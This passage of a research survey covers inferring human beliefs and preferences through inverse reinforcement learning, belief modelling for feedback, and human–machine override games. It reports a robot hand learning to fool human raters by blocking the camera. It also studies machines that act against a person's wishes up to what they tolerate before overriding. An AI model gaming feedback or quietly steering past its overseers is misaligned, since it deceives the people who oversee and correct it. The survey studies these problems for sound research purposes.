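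Simulated users are still useful for comparing agents under identical conditions. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for this and repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. But simulated users are a weak basis for deciding how often an agent should ask clarifying questions. In the example with two meanings, a user who answered wrongly one time in five was enough to cancel the whole benefit of asking.

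### Learning task models from records of work

An agent could also learn what users leave unsaid from the way they work. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer task models from screenshots and records of mouse and keyboard use. Their "task model" is a tree of goals and steps without probabilities or rewards, so it is narrower than the one in this report's first section. Their "objective model" describes a person's purposes and is unrelated to the objective task model.

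A language model first works out what each click or keystroke did by comparing the screenshots before and after it. It then groups these events into activities and sorts the activities into tasks, since people often switch between several. For each task, it builds a model of purpose, which breaks the goal into smaller ones, and a separate model of procedure, which describes the order of the steps. The procedure can contain sequences, steps repeated for each item in a list, and steps repeated until some condition holds. It can't contain choices, because a recording shows only the option the person took.

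The two models may divide the same work differently. If someone sets up accounts for two reviewers, the model of purpose may contain a separate goal for each reviewer, while the model of procedure contains one loop. To reconcile them, the method keeps the loop and attaches a goal to each part of it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the sorting by cutting up recordings of up to 15 tasks and mixing the pieces. The method's grouping agreed almost perfectly with the true one (0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They also had language models judge the descriptions of individual steps in 38 recorded sessions. GPT-5.5 rated 75% of the method's descriptions accurate, against 30% for an existing method that summarises workflows. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the figures were 88% and 69%, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge.

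The researchers also turned task models into written instructions for a small language model, GPT-5 mini, and tested it on similar tasks. It succeeded on 18.6% of them with these instructions, 14.3% with the best alternative way of using the recordings, and 8.6% with no instructions. The paper describes the gain over the best alternative, about four percentage points, as a 30% improvement.

Such recordings can contain private information, which Jiang and colleagues suggest removing first. The recordings also show only what a person did based on their task model. A recording of the driver who always takes the back road would accurately show how to take that road, but not that the driver overestimates the chance of a jam.

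## Inferring what people want when their beliefs about the task are wrong

As the road example showed, two drivers can take the slow road for different reasons. One may believe that the fast road's accident risk is 10% and value an accident at −50, while the other knows that the risk is 1% but values an accident at less than −190. A machine choosing a road on the driver's behalf should take the fast road for the first driver, who only overestimates the risk, and the slow road for the second, who wants to avoid an accident even at the true risk.

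If the driver believes the risk is p and values a safe arrival at 10 and an accident at x, the fast road is worth 10 − p(10 − x) to them. Taking the slow road, which is worth 8, therefore shows only that

p(10 − x) > 2.

Watching the driver choose again as the slow road gets better or worse would determine the product p(10 − x), but not p or x separately. Suppose there is also a third road that gives 10 on arrival, and a sign lists its accident risk as 2%. If the driver prefers this road to the slow one, x must be above −90, so they must think the fast road's risk is more than 2%. The machine can then infer that the driver has a false belief, but only by assuming that the driver believes the sign.

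### What behaviour alone can reveal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer a reward function from behaviour. They all have to assume something about how people get from what they want to what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

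Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help the machine, because some absurd explanations are very simple. A driver who always takes the slow road might want nothing at all and take it anyway. They might want only to do whatever they are doing at each moment. Or they might want not to do it, and always pick the action they want least. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the driver's policy. A program that describes any of these drivers needs little more than that, but a realistic explanation also needs details such as how strongly each bias affects this person.

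A realistic explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. The behaviour of a driver who wants to avoid accidents and is fairly good at it could be that of a driver who wants accidents and is correspondingly bad at causing them. Further observation can't rule out the opposite explanation, since the argument assumes that the machine already has the person's whole policy. Without assumptions about the planner, the machine can't choose a safe compromise either. Whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

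Armstrong and Mindermann prove parts of this and argue informally for the rest, including their conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes and so must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a roughly rational way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer what people want. In practice, a designer can safely ignore the explanation that a driver is trying to crash. It is harder to choose between sensible explanations, such as fear and misinformation, using assumptions that are only approximately right.

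### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the stakes are higher:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( β Q(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose β is 1 and a driver values an accident at −50 but believes the risk is 3%. The fast road is then worth 8.2 to them, and they take it on 55% of trips. If they knew the true risk, they would take it on 80%. A machine designed to assume they know the true risk will infer from the 55% that they value an accident at −170. It would then avoid a road with a true risk of 2%, which this driver would want to take if they knew the risk.

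Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a wrong model of the person is harmless. In one version of their analysis, two reward functions count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A wrong model is harmless if the person behaves as the model would predict for a reward function equivalent to their own. A wrong β passes this test because someone with a β of 2 behaves like someone with a β of 1 whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking.

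A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Under Boltzmann rationality with a discount factor of γ, a reward function R leads to the same behaviour as

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. If γ is right, it doesn't matter which of these reward functions the machine infers, because they all rank policies in the same order. But suppose the machine assumes a γ of 0.95 and the person's is 0.94. The added terms then contain a spurious reward of 0.01Φ(s′) for reaching s′. If Φ is 1,000 at the café, the machine credits the driver with an extra 10 points for every visit. The driver's behaviour can't rule this out, although a method that prefers small rewards might avoid it.

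*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures such errors using a distance between reward functions. The distance is calculated by removing differences that never affect how the functions rank policies, then rescaling both functions to the same size. Comparing the rewards directly doesn't work, because two functions with tiny rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the rankings are identical. Using this measure, Skalse and Abate found that a very mild error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

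This result shows what can happen, and the typical error may be smaller. A longer paper by Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people did cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues on machines that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between, a mistake that can be catastrophic. A machine would make this mistake if it treated a driver's use of the slow road as a preference when the driver had never heard of the fast one.

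### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

One response is to build a richer model of the person and infer all of it at once. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for imaginary people who walk through a small town to get lunch. Their method considers many possible people, who differ in which restaurants they like, which they believe are open, how random their choices are and how steeply they discount the future. Some discount hyperbolically and foresee that their preferences will flip, while others don't. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible person θ after the machine has seen a walk:

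P(θ | walk) ∝ P(walk | θ) P(θ)

Suppose a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. She may have avoided the shorter route because she knew she would give in to the doughnuts. The long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed today, so she may have been on her way there and settled for the café. The method keeps both explanations and works out what each implies about her preferences. If she thought the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes them.

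This can reverse the conclusion from a simple count. In another example, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by the long route. A method that ignores changes of preference over time infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' method gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour suggests that they see the doughnuts as a temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared the method with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and these people rated temptation the best explanation. In a second experiment, 71 people didn't have this information and wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the method's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. The third experiment was less convincing. Of 50 people who saw the walker eat doughnuts twice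 and visit the café once, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Because the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences, all three experiments test only whether the method agrees with people.

### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

A person's mistaken beliefs are easier to infer when their goal is already known, because odd behaviour can then be attributed to those beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that starts with someone's behaviour on tasks with known rewards. It searches for the transition model that would make the person's actions close to optimal, and treats this model as what they believe their actions do. It then uses those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

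The method works better with several known tasks. If the person always heads for the same target, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain everything they do. With many targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain why they act differently for each one.

In one simulation, a user moved around a 7-by-7 grid but was confused about which button did what. In another, the user had to steer an object to a target but kept overshooting because they believed it had no inertia. The method correctly identified the mistaken belief about inertia. It also learned the grid users' beliefs accurately, especially when they mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere. On the grid, Reddy and colleagues also tried to infer the user's rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed when it assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, but succeeded when given the beliefs the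 new method had learned. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions made more sense on the assumption that they thought the game ran more slowly than it did, which would have made all the forces weaker. The researchers used this to build an assistant. When a player in state s gives the command a_h, the assistant works out where the player expects it to lead and carries out the command a that comes closest to that in the real game:

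a = argmin_a D( T_h(· | s, a_h), T(· | s, a) )

T_h is the transition model the player seems to believe, T is the real one, and D measures how far apart their predictions are.

Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. With it, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 without the assistant to 5.25 with it. The assistant often replaced the player's commands, but average agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not fall (4.83 without the assistant and 5.50 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant).

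The assistant helped, but these results don't show that the players had false beliefs. The spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average with the assistant, and the study didn't test whether slowing it down alone would have helped as much. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know how the world works but plan with a simpler model because the accurate one is too complicated for them to use. The assistant could be useful in either case, but telling players that gravity is stronger than they think would help only if they were wrong about it.

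As the misplaced phone example showed, a person can also have the right task model but a wrong belief about the present state because they have forgotten something. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a machine can infer how forgetful someone is from their actions. A simulated user has to look at an object in a room, walk down a corridor and turn towards a matching object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability θ. The user knows how forgetful they are and plans accordingly.

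With a θ of 0.4, the memory of a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps. If the user also looked at the object on the two steps before, the chance that at least one memory lasts is 37%, so it makes sense to look for longer. Users with this θ did so, and one with a θ of 0.7 went back to check again. A user who forgot everything immediately guessed without looking, which is the best policy for someone with no memory. All of them would have seemed irrational to an observer who assumed they had perfect memory.

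For each possible value of θ, the method keeps a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the values and guesses that made the action likely. Its average error in estimating θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. The method took longer to distinguish some values, such as 0.4 and 0.6, because they often led to the same actions.

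Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind users of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them what to do. It mostly left users alone if their θ was 0.3 or lower, gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and some instructions, and relied more on instructions when θ was 0.9 or higher, since those users would forget a reminder almost at once. The accuracy figures come from favourable conditions, however. The true θ was always one of the 11 candidate values, and the machine was given the maze, the user's goal and the way memories faded, which is less regular in real people.

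Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour may not reveal its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI systems, using the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has correctly learned how each treatment affects ordinary patients, and doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Two models of how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done, but the better treatment for the new patients is different under each model. On a scale where outcomes range from 0 to 1, an observer can conclude only that the AI believes the second treatment is between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first. If the whole range had been above zero, the observer could have predicted that the AI would choose the second treatment without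 knowing which model it had.

### Feedback on what people think happened

People also teach machines by rating their behaviour, and these ratings depend on what the person thinks the machine did. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked to the camera as if it was holding the ball, and people rated the attempt highly. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera.

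*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the machine should attribute a rating to what the evaluator believes happened. When the evaluator mistakenly thinks they saw a grasp, a machine that accounts for this belief would treat a high rating as evidence that grasping is good, and would have no reason to reward the hand for blocking the view.

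They assume that evaluators think in terms of *features*, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The evaluator's *ontology*, λ, gives the true strength of each feature ω in a sequence of events ξ. Their *feature belief*, ε, gives the strength that they believe each feature has after seeing an observation o, such as a video. If R(ω) is how much they value each feature, then

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) R(ω) and G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R(ω).

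G is the true *return*, which is how good the events were by the evaluator's own standards. G_O is the *observation return*, which is the rating the evaluator gives. If a grasp is worth 1, the video of the hand in front of the ball gets a rating of 1 because it looks like a grasp, but its true return is 0.

The machine has access only to the ratings and must infer the true return from them. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, it infers what kind of stories a girl called Alice likes. She gives a rating of 1 to a story with an unusual structure and a moral lesson, and a rating of 4 to a story with three times as much of the unusual structure and twice as much of the moral lesson. If u and m are the values of the two features, then u + m = 1 and 3u + 2m = 4, so u is 2 and m is −1. From her ratings of two more stories, the machine infers that rule-breaking is worth −2 to her and scariness 1.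 It can then predict how much she would like any story made from these four features.

A belief model is *complete* if the ratings determine the true return of every possible sequence of events. Otherwise the ratings also fit other return functions, which is called *ambiguity*. Completeness is guaranteed when the true features of any sequence can be written as a weighted sum of the feature beliefs behind the ratings. The evaluator's beliefs can be wrong, but they must vary enough from one observation to the next. Prior knowledge can make up for missing variation. If the machine were told in advance that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it wouldn't need Alice's rating of a scary story.

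In another example, someone rates computer programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. If they don't notice a flaw in any program, their ratings contain no information about how much they dislike flaws. The machine might even infer that the person likes flaws. Suppose they rate the flawed program 1, then rate a similar program −9 because they spot its flaw. A flaw must be worth −10 to them, so the true return of the first program is also −9. The machine can correct the first rating only if it has information that the evaluator missed the flaw.

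An exact belief model requires knowing a lot about someone, and Lang and Forré don't expect a machine to have one, so they define a weaker condition. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the other allows. Suppose an evaluator of driving videos cares only about danger, which for them is twice the amount of speeding plus three times the amount of tailgating. A model with separate features for speeding and tailgating, but none for danger, can still cover the evaluator's model. For this, the danger the evaluator sees in each video must equal twice the speeding plus three times the tailgating that they see according to the model.

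If a covering model is complete, the machine can use it to recover the true return without knowing the evaluator's own model. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, and often more. A machine that knew how this evaluator thinks about danger could learn what they want from a single rating, but with the covering model it needs two, for videos in which the evaluator sees different mixtures of speeding and tailgating. Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the evaluator's, but also tends to increase the number of ratings required.

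Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they haven't tested it on real evaluators. They suggest building covering models from *foundation models*, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. They are optimistic mainly because researchers have found ways to translate language models' internal activity into concepts that people understand, using the kind of weighted sums that covering requires. But the translation has to work for the evaluator's mistaken beliefs as well as for the facts. In the robot hand example, the foundation model would have to represent both that the hand was in front of the ball and that someone watching from the camera's angle would think the hand was holding the ball.

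## Working together when the human can override the machine

Suppose a car must choose between a fast road worth 9.4 and a slow road worth 8. Its driver is too worried about the fast road and values it at only 4, and the car has both values for that road. The driver can take the wheel and turn onto the slow road, but doing so is a nuisance. The *override cost* measures that nuisance in the driver's own terms. If it is 2 and the car heads for the fast road, the driver takes over and the trip is worth 8 − 2 = 6. The car would have done better to choose the slow road itself, even though the fast road is better.

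### Committing to a policy in advance

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for a machine that knows exactly what the human believes. A *multi-view decision process* is a Markov decision process with two transition models, μ₁ for the machine and μ₂ for the human. The machine's model is correct and the human's may be wrong, but the machine and human share the same reward function and discount factor.

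The machine announces a policy for the whole task and commits to it. The human then picks the policy that is best according to μ₂, given what the machine will do. Economists call this arrangement of a leader and a follower a *Stackelberg game*. If u₁ and u₂ are the expected discounted rewards under the two models, the machine looks for the policy π₁ that maximises

u₁(π₁, B(π₁)), where B(π₁) = argmax_π₂ u₂(π₁, π₂).

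The human chooses the response B(π₁) using the wrong model, and the machine evaluates the result using the right one. Dimitrakakis and colleagues think of B(π₁) as the behaviour a person would settle into after getting used to the machine, not as a description of how people plan.

A machine that can commit to a policy can benefit from acting at random. Suppose the car takes the fast road on a fraction q of trips and the slow road on the rest, and the driver must decide whether to take the wheel before knowing which road the car will take. A driver who lets the car drive expects a value of 4q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 4q. Taking over is worth 6, so the driver lets the car drive when q is below one half. With q just under one half, the actual value of the average trip is about 8.7, which is more than the driver would get by driving.

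Finding the best commitment is hard in general. What the human does now depends on what the machine will do later, so the best policy may depend on the history of the task as well as its present state. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method that works backwards from the last step. In each state s, and for each action a₂ that the machine might want from the human, it solves a linear program:

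maximise Σ_{a₁} π₁(a₁ | s) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

subject to Σ_{a₁} π₁(a₁ | s) Q₂(s, a₁, a₂) ≥ Σ_{a₁} π₁(a₁ | s) Q₂(s, a₁, a′₂) for every other action a′₂.

Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of a pair of actions under the two models. The constraint ensures that the human will want to do a₂. The program finds the mixture of machine actions with the highest real value under that constraint, and the method then keeps the best of these solutions. For the two roads, the best a₂ is to leave the car alone, and the solution is the random policy above.

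### What it costs to ignore the disagreement

A simpler machine could plan as if the human agreed with it. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that this never works better than taking μ₂ into account. They also prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the simpler machine's loss compared with the best joint policy is at most

2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)².

Here ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ measures the difference between the two models in the same way as ε_T in the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 800 times this difference. (A copy of the paper on a Harvard website has an extra γ in the numerator, which makes the multiplier 760.) No policy can earn more than 20, so the bound is informative only if the difference is below 0.025. For a driver who estimates a 1% risk as 3%, the difference is 0.04 and the bound is 32. For the driver who estimates it as 10%, the bound is 144.

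Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma gives a tighter bound. When the human responds to a fixed machine policy using the wrong model, the loss is at most twice the error in the value of any one pair of policies, for the same reason that a planner with a wrong model can lose twice the lemma's bound. This limits the loss to 11 for the driver who believes 3% and to 25 for the driver who believes 10%, though 25 is still more than anyone could lose.

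Another theorem in the paper describes when a machine is sure to gain by using what it knows about the human. The guaranteed gain is larger if the human strongly prefers their current response to any other. It is also larger if a change in the machine's policy has a big effect in reality but a small one in the human's model, because the machine can then improve its behaviour without changing the human's response.

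### Two simulated tasks

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested their method in *intervention games*, where the human can accept the machine's action or incur a penalty to replace it. One game takes place on a highway whose faster lanes are riskier. The human overestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of up to 50 and wants to drive in a slower lane than is best. In the other game, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid has to find food while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The human overestimates how often moves, especially diagonal ones, go wrong. Both games last 100 steps, with γ = 0.95.

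A machine that used the human's model did considerably better than one that ignored the disagreement, and also better than the human's own policy. Random policies did only slightly better than deterministic ones. The larger the human's error, the further the results fell short of the best joint policy.

When the penalty for overriding was small, ignoring the disagreement did even worse than following the human's wrong model. In the two-road example, if the car tries to take the fast road, the driver overrides it, ends up on the slow road anyway, and incurs a penalty of 2. When the penalty was larger, the human tolerated more from the machine, and the results came closer to those of the best joint policy. The highway game is weaker evidence for this, because a single parameter set the penalties for both overriding and driving slowly.

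In these simulations the machine knew the human's model exactly. Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017) reported in an earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games*, that a machine can be a useful helper even if its beliefs about the human's model are inaccurate. The machine does not learn the model from the human's behaviour in either paper.

### When a person will override a proposal

Çelikok and colleagues take up that problem and drop the assumption that the human sees the machine's whole policy. At each step, the machine proposes one action. The human sees the proposal and either allows it or replaces it with another action, at an override cost of c_h. The human can override every proposal, so they never lose an option. The car can no longer use the random policy, because the driver sees which road it has picked before deciding whether to intervene.

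The designer can also give the machine its own penalty for each override, c_m. In a car, a positive c_m discourages the machine from forcing the driver to take control. In an aircraft, the designer might make c_m negative to encourage the machine to safely provoke an override when the pilot's attention is drifting.

To decide about a proposal, the human needs some idea of what the machine will do afterwards. Çelikok and colleagues mostly study a *machine-optimistic* human, who expects the machine to agree with them from the next step onwards. They chose this model because people often simplify decisions by being optimistic and because it gives a simple rule.

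Let b be the human's belief state, a_m the machine's proposal, and V_h and Q_h the values in the human's own task model. Allowing the proposal is worth Q_h(b, a_m) to an optimistic human, who expects optimal behaviour afterwards. Overriding with some action a is worth Q_h(b, a) − c_h. If the cost is the same for every action, the best override is the action the human would have chosen alone, and it is worth V_h(b) − c_h. The human therefore overrides if and only if

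V_h(b) − Q_h(b, a_m) > c_h.

In words, people intervene when the proposal looks worse than their own choice by more than the trouble of intervening.

There is also a middle road, which gives 9.5 on arrival and has a true accident risk of 0.5%. The driver, who overestimates every risk tenfold, believes this road's risk is 5%. An accident still counts as −50, and an override still subtracts 2.

| Proposal | Value to the driver | Gap to the slow road | Driver's response | What the trip is really worth |
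|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow road | 8 | 0 | Allows it | 8 |
| Middle road | 6.525 | 1.475 | Allows it | 9.2 |
| Fast road | 4 | 4 | Overrides it | 6 |

The driver thinks the middle road is a mistake, but too small a one to justify taking the wheel. The car can therefore gain 1.2 over the slow road without changing the driver's mind. If the override cost were 1, the driver would reject both of the riskier roads, and the car could do no better than the slow one. If it were above 4, the driver would allow the fast road.

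The same rule protects the human when they are right and the machine is wrong. Any proposal they allow is then at most c_h worse than the best action, and each override loses them c_h, so they lose at most T × c_h over T steps. This protection is weak when c_h is high, which is how Çelikok and colleagues represent people who rely on automation too much. They use a low c_h to represent people who use it too little.

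Optimism about the machine can also leave people worse off. Suppose a driver wants to take a motorway with no exits, but the car proposes a country lane, and then a poor turn at each of three junctions. If each proposal looks 1.5 worse than the best alternative at that moment, the driver allows all four, expecting each to be the last, and loses 6 by their own estimate. A driver who expected all four proposals would override the car at the start, losing 2, and take the motorway. Çelikok and colleagues leave the case of people who adapt to the machine's habits to future work. The rule also predicts only what people will tolerate, and they might not approve of a machine that uses this tolerance in its plans.

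### Learning from overrides

A car that doesn't know the driver's beliefs or override cost can learn about both from the driver's responses. Suppose it considers nine equally likely kinds of driver. Each kind multiplies every accident risk by 1, 6 or 10 and has an override cost of 1, 2 or 5.

On the first day the car proposes the fast road, and the driver overrides it. A driver with the correct risks would never do that. A driver who multiplies the risks by 6 thinks the fast road is 1.6 worse than the slow one, and would override only if the cost is 1. A driver who multiplies them by 10 thinks it is 4 worse, and would override if the cost is 1 or 2. This leaves three of the nine candidates.

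On the second day the car proposes the middle road, and the driver allows it. This rules out the driver who multiplies risks by 10 and has an override cost of 1, since the gap would be 1.475, which is more than that cost. The two remaining candidates are a driver who multiplies by 6 and has a cost of 1, and one who multiplies by 10 and has a cost of 2. Both reject the fast road and allow the other two, so the car can't tell them apart by making proposals, and it doesn't need to while the roads stay the same.

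Proposing the fast road on the first day was a gamble. If c_m is 1, that proposal is worth 8.6 on average. The middle road is worth about 9.0, because only one of the nine candidates would reject it, so it is the better proposal for a single trip. But six of the nine would allow the fast road every day. If the car and driver will make at least five trips together, it is better to try the fast road first and adapt to the response than to stay with the middle road.

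Çelikok and colleagues have the machine make this trade-off by treating its uncertainty about the human as part of the state. This makes the problem a *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, in which the value of a proposal includes the benefit of what the machine will learn from the human's response. To plan, the machine repeatedly samples a candidate model of the human from its current beliefs and simulates how the rest of the task might go with that human.

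The possible human models fall into finitely many behavioural classes, so the machine can start with a large sample, work out in advance how each model would respond, and discard those that predict the wrong response. If too few are left, it can create more by slightly changing the remaining ones, although the experiments never required this.

The method's certainty depends on the simulated human being consistent. A machine-optimistic human with a given model always responds to a proposal in the same way, so one contrary response eliminates a candidate model. If a real driver once took the wheel by accident, the method could eliminate the correct model.

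### Getting past the doughnut shop

In one experiment by Çelikok and colleagues, a simulated human asks the machine to drive them to a vegan restaurant, which they prefer to a doughnut shop. The human discounts hyperbolically, with k = 7.5, so they give in to temptation when the doughnuts are close. The shortest route goes past a doughnut shop, and a detour that avoids the temptation takes two more steps.

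The machine knows the map and the rewards, and it discounts rewards by a constant factor of 0.95. It doesn't know k or the override cost, so it starts with 2,000 combinations of the two.

| Override cost | The human's response | Where they eat |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.01) | Overrides whenever they disagree | Doughnut shop |
| Medium (0.21) | Overrides on the shortest route but allows the detour | Vegan restaurant, two steps later |
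| High (0.4 or more) | Allows the shortest route | Vegan restaurant |

When overriding took a medium amount of effort, the machine first tried the shortest route, and the human took over near the doughnut shop. In later episodes the machine took the detour. The human allowed it because, at the point where the routes separate, saving two steps wasn't worth the effort of overriding. Humans with a k of 0.5 or less agreed with the machine and never intervened.

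The human weighs the penalties for overriding the machine against discounted rewards. With k = 7.5, the reward of 20 for leaving the vegan restaurant counts for 20/76, or about 0.26, when it is ten steps away. A small penalty now can therefore outweigh a large reward later, which here works in favour of the detour. The experiment measures success by the undiscounted sum of rewards, and by that standard the human is clearly better off at the vegan restaurant, although a human standing outside the doughnut shop would judge by discounted rewards.

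### Who teaches whom

Çelikok and colleagues returned to the food-and-shelter game to study a disagreement about probabilities. Every move has a 10% chance of failing and sending the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The simulated human overestimates this probability by 0.45 for straight moves and 0.9 for diagonal ones, and so believes that straight moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves always fail. The override cost is 0.05, and the machine loses 0.2 whenever the human overrides it.

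The machine inferred both the error and the override cost within about 10 of the 100 steps. It earned more than the human would have alone, and more than a machine that ignored the human. Its advantage came from states where the human allowed a diagonal move. The human expected such a move to end in a random neighbouring cell, so they presumably allowed it when they didn't much care which cell came next.

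Ten steps is fast, but the conditions were easy. The machine considered 1,200 combinations of error and cost, over ranges that included the true values. It also used the correct structure for the human's error and correctly assumed that the human followed the override rule exactly.

Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the two models, so that the human's model was right and the machine's was wrong. A machine that ignored the human did very badly, because the human kept overriding it, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. A machine that inferred the human's model soon did about as well as the human. The researchers write that the human "effectively teaches the machine" through overrides.

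However, the machine learned the human's model. Its own estimate of how often moves fail stayed wrong throughout, and it proposed good moves because it predicted that the human would reject bad ones. If the human left, it would presumably go back to its old policy. The change in its behavior also depended on the 0.2 penalty, without which it would have had little reason to avoid overrides.

The machine did not work out who was right in either experiment. It acted on its own model as far as the human's tolerance and its own penalty made worthwhile, which helped when the model was correct but could have done harm otherwise. However, with an override cost of 0.05, a human who is right can lose at most 5 over 100 steps.

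The machine can need the human's help even when both have the correct model. In a third version of the experiment, a machine that ignored the human did worse than the human because its approximate planning method sometimes picked a poor move. A machine that learned to predict the human's overrides did about as well as the human.

### How people treat a machine's advice

All these humans were simulated. Experiments suggest that real people also reject good proposals, though not always for the reasons in the override rule. Çelikok and colleagues cite work by Altshuler and Sarne in which people misjudged an assistant's performance because they underestimated how much depended on chance. In the same way, a driver who has an accident on a road with a 1% risk may blame the car's choice of road.

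Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 people to predict whether defendants in Florida would commit another crime within two years. Each person judged 50 real cases, saw a computer program's predictions, and could then change their answers. They knew the program was right 68% of the time. Their accuracy was 60.2% before they saw the predictions and 61.6% afterwards.

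The participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. They had often agreed with the program from the start, but when they disagreed, they switched to its answer only 23% of the time. In a follow-up study, people relied on the advice more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended.

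Paying people to follow advice works much like raising the override cost. They accept more proposals, good or bad, and this program was wrong about a third of the time. The machine in the doughnut experiment instead treated the override cost as fixed and looked for a better proposal that the human would accept.

Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015), in *When Suboptimal Rules*, tested that approach on people. In one of their games, the player bids for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner knows the value and accepts any bid that is at least as high. The company is worth x times as much to the player. If x is 1.8, a bid of 60 loses money on average, because it succeeds only when the company is worth 60 or less to its owner. The average value to the owner is then 30, so the player pays 60 for something worth an average of 54 to them. The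 best bid is 0 when x is below 2 and 100 when x is above 2. Without advice, only 3% of bids were optimal.

One adviser always recommended the best bid. Another recommended a bid closer to what people find intuitive, such as 25.6 when x is 1.8. For someone who would otherwise bid 60, following the first adviser saves 3.6 on average, while following the second saves about 2.9. The second adviser is therefore better if people are at least 22% more likely to follow its advice.

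| Share of bids within 10 of the best one | Optimal advice | Suboptimal advice |
|---|---|---|
| x below 2 | 35% | 40% |
| x above 2 | 43% | 64% |

The players' expected profits were also higher with the suboptimal adviser. In a second game, people had to estimate the probability that two students in a class share a birthday, which is much higher than most people expect. Depending on the size of the class, 28–38% of those who received the right answer from the adviser still gave an estimate that was off by more than 20 percentage points. When the adviser shifted its answer towards people's intuitions, the share fell to 16–32%.

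Each group in each game had only 50 people, and the significance tests compared three groups at once, including one that received no advice, so the tests don't establish by themselves that suboptimal advice beats optimal advice. There is some evidence that the advisers' reputations mattered. When x was 1 or 3, both advisers recommended the same bid, but people were more likely to follow the adviser that had made more intuitive recommendations elsewhere. Elmalech and colleagues think these people had come to trust it more.

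That trust might not last if people found out that the adviser was deliberately giving suboptimal advice. The players didn't learn their results until the end, so they had little chance to notice. Levy and Sarne point out in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction* that most methods for giving suboptimal advice were designed for a single decision and may not work as well when the same person receives advice repeatedly.

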